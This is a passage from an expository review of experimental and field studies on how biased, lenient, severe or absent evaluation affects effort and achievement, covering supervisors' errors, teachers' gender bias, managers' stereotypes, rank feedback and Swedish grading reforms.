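Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016), in *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal*, told 84 participants in Rome exactly how often a computerised supervisor would make mistakes, whereas workers in Rosaz's experiment had to guess how often the evaluator lied. The researchers then asked the participants whether they would do a dull task under each of three contracts.

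Participants counted the ones in tables of digits for 40 minutes. Each person's target was 90% of their pace in an earlier trial, and reaching it was supposed to earn them €6.60. Of the three contracts, the fair one always paid correctly, the severe one denied the reward to 80% of those who had earned it, and the lenient one paid everyone who had earned it and 80% of those who hadn't. After participants had answered for all three, the computer chose which contract would apply to them. About half the sessions also paid €5.28 regardless of performance.

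Both faulty contracts have a J of 0.2, and reaching the target raises expected pay by €1.32 under both. A worker who cares only about expected pay would treat them alike.

| Contract | Chose to work, no fixed payment | Chose to work, with fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Severe | 32.5% | 54.5% |
| Lenient | 62.5% | 70.5% |

Denying deserved rewards reduced willingness to work more than granting undeserved ones did, and the difference was statistically significant in both columns. Across both groups, the severe contract reduced the share willing to work by about 43 percentage points and the lenient one by about 20. Rad and colleagues' language model, by contrast, learned less with false positives than with false negatives at the same J. The people in this experiment only had to decide whether the task was worth doing, a decision the model doesn't make.

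Marchegiani and colleagues explain the result by loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Under the severe contract, someone who works has reason to hope for the reward but will probably be disappointed. If losses count twice as much as gains, that prospect cuts the incentive to work from €1.32 to €0.26. Under the lenient contract, the person who skips the work is the one who gambles and may be disappointed, which raises the incentive to €2.38.

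Regret could also explain these choices, since people who get nothing would regret working under the severe contract and regret not working under the lenient one. People may also object more to an unfair rule when it works against them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It does suggest a reason for lenient ratings besides the favouritism in economic models, because an evaluator who can't avoid mistakes may get more work from people by erring on the generous side.

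This experiment also lacked a no-feedback condition, which here would be a contract that paid the same whether or not people worked. That contract would give people no financial reason to do the task, so even the severe contract should get more work out of those who respond only to money. The results concern willingness to start the task, not quality or persistence. Of the 45 people who went on to do the task, 44 reached the target.

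### Distrust, resentment and giving up

Unlike a standard training algorithm, people consider who is giving the feedback and why. If an evaluator profits from misleading them, game theory, strictly applied, can predict that they will ignore the feedback completely. In experiments, evaluators tell the truth more often than this theory predicts, and recipients believe them more often than it predicts.

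Evaluators' motives affect how willing they are to mislead. Rosaz cites an experiment by Gneezy in which 36% of people lied when lying gained them $1 and cost someone else $1. Only 17% lied when the other person's loss rose to $10, but 52% did when their own gain also rose to $10. A listener who knows what the evaluator stands to gain can therefore better judge how much to believe, although people in the misinformation experiment described earlier corrected too little.

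Suspicion that feedback may be false can also weaken the effect of honest feedback. In an experiment by Ederer and Fehr, which Rosaz summarises, workers competed for a prize and received no feedback, feedback that had to be true, or feedback that the evaluator could falsify. Most evaluators told the truth even when they could have lied. Workers responded to the feedback, but made less effort when it might have been false than when they knew it was true. Rosaz doesn't report how workers whose feedback might have been false compared with those who received none.

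People can also lose trust in feedback over time. Mohnen and Pokorny found that workers adjusted their effort to feedback that might have been a lie, but not when they dealt with the same evaluator over a long period. The employees in Rosaz's experiment changed partners every round, so they had little chance to learn whom to distrust. Evaluators in Mohnen and Pokorny's experiment could also stay silent, and they preferred silence to lying when a worker's ability was low. A worker who understood this could treat silence as bad news, so a lack of feedback may itself be a signal when the evaluator could have given some.

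Marchegiani and colleagues cite research in which employees who thought a rating was unfair reacted against the pay system and lost motivation. Their own participants dealt only with a computer, so the drop under the severe contract can't be revenge on a supervisor. Without a fixed payment, half of the participants were willing to work under the fair contract but not under the severe one. Marchegiani and colleagues suspect that errors by a human supervisor would widen the gap between the effects of severity and leniency.

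## Field studies of biased appraisal and grading

Experimenters can deliberately give people false feedback, but schools and employers have good reasons not to, so field studies of bias mostly compare people whose evaluators are more biased with people whose evaluators are less biased. These comparisons measure the harm from bias relative to fairer evaluation. Other field studies have a no-feedback baseline, comparing people who receive an evaluation with people who don't, but the evaluations are usually meant to be accurate.

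### Teachers' marks against blind marks

Researchers can estimate a teacher's gender bias by comparing the teacher's marks with those of blind examiners, who don't know whose paper they are marking and so can't favour boys or girls. Suppose the boys in a class average 74 from their teacher and 70 from blind examiners, while the girls average 73 from the teacher and 75 from the examiners. The teacher has marked boys 4 points too high and girls 2 points too low, a bias of 6 points in favour of boys.

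To measure gender bias among primary school teachers in Tel Aviv, Lavy and Sand (2018), in *On the Origins of Gender Gaps in Human Capital*, compared the marks teachers gave their own pupils on school exams with the marks outside examiners gave blind on national exams. The schools assigned teachers and pupils to classes at random, so the more biased teachers didn't systematically get different pupils. Compared with having a teacher who marked more fairly, having one who favoured boys raised boys' achievement in middle and high school and lowered girls'. It also made boys more likely, and girls less likely, to take advanced mathematics.

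Teachers' bias sometimes favours girls. In Israel's school-leaving exams, *Do Gender Stereotypes Reduce Girls' Human Capital Outcomes?* found bias against boys in every subject it covered. Terrier (2020), in *Boys lag behind*, found that teachers in 35 French middle schools also favoured girls. In sixth grade, girls' marks from their maths teachers were 6% higher than boys'. In classes whose teacher was one standard deviation more biased against boys, boys' progress relative to girls was 0.123 standard deviations lower in maths and 0.106 lower in French than in similar classes. A maths teacher with that much more bias also made girls 3.6 percentage points more likely, relative to boys, to choose a scientific track in high school.

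Terrier attributes 6% of boys' decline relative to girls in middle-school maths to biased marking, although the 2016 version of the paper put the share at 21%. Biased marks could have contributed to this relative decline by encouraging girls, discouraging boys or both, so neither figure shows that boys learned less than they would have with fair marks.

A teacher's mark can differ from a blind mark for reasons other than bias. In *Teachers' Perceptions of Students' Mathematics Proficiency May Exacerbate Early Gender Gaps*, Robinson-Cimpian, Lubienski and colleagues warn that estimates of a bias towards girls can confuse achievement with teachers' views of pupils' behaviour and effort. A girl who works hard may get a higher mark than a boy with the same test score and then learn more because of that effort, so her mark would predict her progress without causing it.

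Chance can also make favouritism in grading appear to help students. Suppose the girls in one class deserve 70 but have a bad day and average 66 on the blind test. A fair teacher who gives them 70 appears to favour them by 4 points. If they score 70 on a later blind test, that favouritism appears to have raised their scores by 4 points. Researchers can avoid this error by estimating a teacher's bias from one class and its effect from another.

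### Teachers who expect less of girls

Bias may also reach pupils through what a teacher says and does in class. Carlana (2019), in *Implicit Stereotypes*, measured teachers' stereotypes with an Implicit Association Test rather than the marks they gave. The test recorded how quickly teachers paired male and female names with scientific and humanities subjects. Teachers who were faster at pairing male names with science got higher scores for stereotyping.

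Carlana matched the teachers' stereotype scores with the results of about 30,000 pupils in northern Italy. Pupils there usually have the same maths teacher for all three years of middle school, and their family background didn't predict how strongly that teacher held the stereotype. Carlana measured achievement with national tests that a different teacher marked anonymously. Girls scored 0.18 standard deviations below boys in the same class, and the gap grew by about 0.03 for each standard deviation of the teacher's stereotyping. The gap was 0.20 with maths teachers who associated boys with mathematics and 0.15 with those who made the opposite association.

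The wider gap came from girls doing worse in maths, especially those who had started with low scores, while boys' scores didn't change. Girls with more stereotyping maths teachers were also less confident in their mathematical ability and more often chose vocational schools, in line with their teachers' recommendations. Carlana suggests that lower confidence explains at least part of the maths results. Literature teachers' stereotypes had no detectable effect on reading scores.

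Most of the pupils had left middle school before their teachers took the test, so the pupils' performance might have influenced the teachers' scores. Carlana thinks this is unlikely because the teachers had taught for 20 years on average and the results were similar for the last group of pupils, who left after the test.

Another Italian study, *Revealing Stereotypes* by Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, linked teachers' association test scores to the marks they gave. Teachers gave immigrant pupils lower marks than native pupils with the same blind test results, and the gap was larger among maths teachers with stronger stereotypes. When the researchers told some teachers their association test scores before they decided the term's marks, those teachers gave immigrants higher marks.

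### Cashiers under biased managers

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied whether managers' bias affected how well new cashiers worked from day to day in 34 French supermarkets. A computer program set the shifts, so neither cashiers nor managers chose whom they worked with. The managers took an association test that paired French and North African names with words for competence and incompetence. Two-thirds showed a moderate to severe bias against minorities.

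Glover and colleagues compared the same cashier's performance under different managers. They then subtracted the change for majority cashiers, in case biased managers were also worse in general. The table shows the remaining differences.

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers of one standard deviation more bias |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1.6% of shifts | +1.0 percentage point |
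| Minutes worked beyond the scheduled shift | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

The effect on absence is large and the others are small. The true effects may be larger, because a person's score on the association test varies between attempts. Glover and colleagues calculate that this alone could shrink the estimates by a factor of about 1.8. Managers' bias led minority cashiers to miss work more often and stay late less often. Because the stores paid by the hour, they lost an estimated 2.5% of their pay as a result.

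Overall, minority cashiers performed about as well as majority cashiers, but on days with unbiased managers they served 9% more customers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the firm hired only minority applicants who were good enough to match the others despite the bias. Like the incomplete log in the opening example, the firm's records understated what one group could do. Unlike the log, which omitted successes, the records were accurate, but the managers' behaviour had already made the recorded work worse.

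Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably had less contact with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. In a later survey, minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, by about 1.5 percentage points per standard deviation of bias. Cashiers in general scanned 1.5 more items per minute with managers they later remembered. The survey answers don't suggest that biased managers were hostile. Minority cashiers didn't report that these managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or breaks, and biased managers were less likely to tell them to clean, usually the least popular task.

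If that is right, a cashier under a biased manager received less feedback as well as distorted feedback. A cashier with no manager might do even worse. The result differs from Echenique and Li's model, in which evaluators who underestimate a worker end up assessing them more closely, whereas managers who keep their distance have less chance to notice good results.

### Ratings that are too generous or too similar

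Managers can also distort ratings without favouring any group, either by rating everyone too highly (leniency bias) or by giving everyone similar ratings (centrality bias). In *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, Bol (2011) found that both biases were stronger when managers had difficulty gathering information about their employees or had close relationships with them. Employees improved less when their managers showed centrality bias, but Bol found no such harm from leniency.

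The difference makes sense if ratings affect pay. Suppose three employees deserve ratings of 60, 70 and 80, and each point is worth €10. A lenient manager who adds 10 points to each rating still pays the best employee €200 more than the worst. A manager who moves each rating halfway towards the average gives them 65, 70 and 75, which cuts the gap to €100 and halves the reward for improving. Leniency also cuts the gap to €100 if the scale ends at 80, because the second and third employees then both get 80.

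Bol compared more biased ratings with less biased ones, not with having no ratings, and didn't assign managers at random. *Supervisors and performance systems* reports that a supervisor one standard deviation more inclined to give good ratings raised an employee's chance of a "commendable" or "outstanding" rating by 32%, but this may be because the supervisor was lenient or because the supervisor made the employee better at the job.

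### Removing or adding rank feedback

Measuring the effect of evaluation itself requires a group that isn't evaluated. The studies of French stores and Italian schools had no such group, since every cashier had a manager and every pupil had a teacher. Barankay's *Rank Incentives*, a three-year randomised trial with furniture salespeople, varied whether they privately learned how their sales ranked against their colleagues'. Their pay depended on their own sales, not their rank.

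Removing the rankings raised sales by 11%, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Only men's performance changed. Some salespeople also saw benchmarks, the sales needed to reach the top 10%, 25% or 50%. Adding these benchmarks to the rankings improved performance, but only to about the level of salespeople who received no feedback.

The rankings were accurate, so bias can't explain the loss. *Rank Incentives* links it to how the salespeople divided their effort among the several furniture brands they sold. Those who ranked lower than they had expected switched their effort to other brands, and the effect was larger where they had more room to switch. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, paying for one task draws effort to it from others. Here pay didn't depend on rank, and salespeople with a disappointing rank moved effort away from the task it measured. If the sales figures didn't cover all the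 brands, some of the loss may reflect work that moved to the brands left out.

In another experiment, Barankay's *Rankings and Social Tournaments*, some crowd workers learned how they ranked at an online task. Their rank had no effect on current or future pay. Compared with workers who did not get this feedback, they were less likely to return, and those who returned were less productive.

Azmat, Bagues and colleagues (2019), in *What You Don't Know…Can't Hurt You?*, found that good news can also reduce performance. Some of the 977 students in their trial at a Spanish university received their position in the grade distribution every six months for three years. They passed fewer exams and got lower grades than the other students, but were more satisfied.

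Without feedback, most students thought they ranked lower than they did. Azmat and colleagues found that feedback on their rank made students' beliefs more accurate, and that the drop in performance came from those who had underestimated themselves. These students may have worked harder when they believed they were behind, then relaxed when they learned otherwise. By graduation, students who had received feedback and those who hadn't had similar grades. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, under which accurate information helps people get more of what they want. A student who wants to do reasonably well with less work may benefit from the feedback even if their grades fall.

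In a trial at a Bangladeshi sweater factory that paid by the piece, Ashraf (2018) gave some workers monthly feedback on how they compared with others. Workers who received it privately worked harder after good news and less hard after bad news. Making the rankings public led to less effort than private feedback did. In Ashraf's model, social conformity is one force that could lower effort, and it applies only when colleagues can see the ranking.

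Accurate feedback can therefore lower performance after good news in one setting and after bad news in another. A fall in output after a manager introduces appraisals doesn't prove that the appraisals were biased.

### Pupils with and without grades

A larger comparison comes from Sweden, where municipalities could decide between 1969 and 1981 whether to grade pupils in year 6, when most are 12 or 13. Klapp (2014), in *Betygen i grundskolan* ("Grades in compulsory school"), reports on 8,558 pupils born in 1967, only some of whom received grades in year 6. All of them received grades in year 7, which served as the measure of later achievement.

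Grading had no overall effect on later grades, but the effect differed between groups. Pupils with lower cognitive ability did worse if they had received grades in year 6 than similar pupils who hadn't. Girls who had received grades tended to do better than girls who hadn't. A low grade may discourage a pupil who was already struggling, though the comparison doesn't test this explanation directly.

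Teachers assigned the year 7 grades, so the grades aren't an independent measure of performance. If teachers consistently marked some pupils too low, both the feedback and the outcome would contain that bias. The municipalities also chose their own policies, so those that graded pupils may have differed in other ways.

Sjögren (2010), in *Graded children*, looked at outcomes that don't depend on teachers' later marks. The study covered people born between 1954 and 1974 and used the fact that municipalities stopped grading younger children at different times. Sjögren found some evidence that girls who had received grades stayed in education longer, but no significant average effect on boys. Grades made children of the least educated parents more likely to finish high school. Sons of university graduates, however, earned less as adults and were less likely to get a degree if they had received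 grades.

The studies differ on who benefits from grades. Grades hurt weaker pupils in the first comparison but helped children from less educated families in the second. *Sweden's School Reforms to Postpone First Grade to Middle School* (Nguyen, Mergele and Zierow, 2020) interprets Sjögren's results as showing benefits for pupils with low academic ability, but parental education is only a rough guide to ability. The effects on grades a year later may also differ from the effects on earnings decades later.

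Grades can do harm that measures of achievement don't capture. After a later Swedish reform moved the first grades from year 8 to year 6, girls who received grades earlier were more likely to have a diagnosis such as depression or anxiety by the end of compulsory school. The increase was largest among girls with low to moderate achievement. *Grades as motivators or stressors* (Liljeröd, Klapp and Jönsson, 2026) examines how older Swedish students think grades affect their motivation. Students' own accounts can help explain why they respond differently to grades, but they don't measure how much the students learn.

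### Why the two comparisons rarely meet

The effect of biased evaluation compared with none is the sum of two differences:

(biased − none) = (accurate − none) + (biased − accurate)

Suppose workers produce 100 units without feedback, 95 with accurate feedback and 92 with biased feedback. Biased feedback reduces output by 8 units compared with no feedback, but only 3 of those units are due to the bias. In another workplace, output might be 100 units without feedback, 110 with accurate feedback and 104 with biased feedback. The bias reduces output by 6 units there, twice as much as in the first workplace, but biased feedback is still better than none.

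Most of the studies of teachers and managers estimate part of the last difference, while those of rankings and grades estimate the one before it. Combining results from separate studies is risky. For example, the average benefit of feedback in Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis (0.41 standard deviations) is much larger than Carlana's 0.03, but this doesn't show that even very biased teachers are better than no feedback. Carlana measured how teachers' stereotypes affect the gap between girls and boys, not how false marks affect a pupil, and the meta-analysis covers different tasks and people.

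Field data seldom include biased evaluation, fair evaluation and no evaluation together. Studies of bias usually rely on differences between evaluators, so everyone in them is evaluated. When a school or employer stops evaluating people, it usually does so for a whole class or workplace, whether the evaluators were fair or not. This also removes the marks researchers could use to calculate bias. Employers also often rely on a manager's judgement because they lack a good independent measure of performance.

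Researchers could avoid some of these problems without giving anyone false marks. If a school system with blind national tests stopped grading one year group in some areas, researchers could estimate teachers' bias from earlier classes or with an association test. They could then compare pupils of more and less biased teachers, with and without grades. If a biased teacher's pupils improved when grading stopped while a fair teacher's pupils got worse, the biased grades would have been worse than none. If the biased teacher's pupils did badly with or without grades, the harm would more likely come from how the teacher taught.

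A stronger design would randomly assign people to accurate, biased or no evaluation and measure performance independently of the evaluator, such as with blind tests or scanning speed. Managers would need to spend equal time with all three groups, or software could deliver the feedback, since the French results suggest that contact alone can affect performance. The researchers would also have to keep pay the same across groups, or they would be testing the effect of unfair bonuses along with false information. Asking people beforehand how well they think they are doing would help separate a change in confidence from a change in skill.

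Such a trial might have to be very large. Researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of Barankay's effect, and about 17,400 in each to detect a difference of 0.03. They would need more if they assigned whole classes or teams, whose members tend to resemble one another, though adjusting for earlier test scores could reduce the number.

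Giving one group biased feedback also raises an ethical problem, because a false appraisal can affect someone's pay, confidence or choice of career. Warning everyone that some feedback may be wrong might lead people to discount accurate feedback too, as workers did in Ederer and Fehr's laboratory experiment. Reducing existing bias would be safer. Researchers could randomly choose which teachers learn their own association scores, as Alesina and colleagues did, and add a group of pupils who receive no marks.
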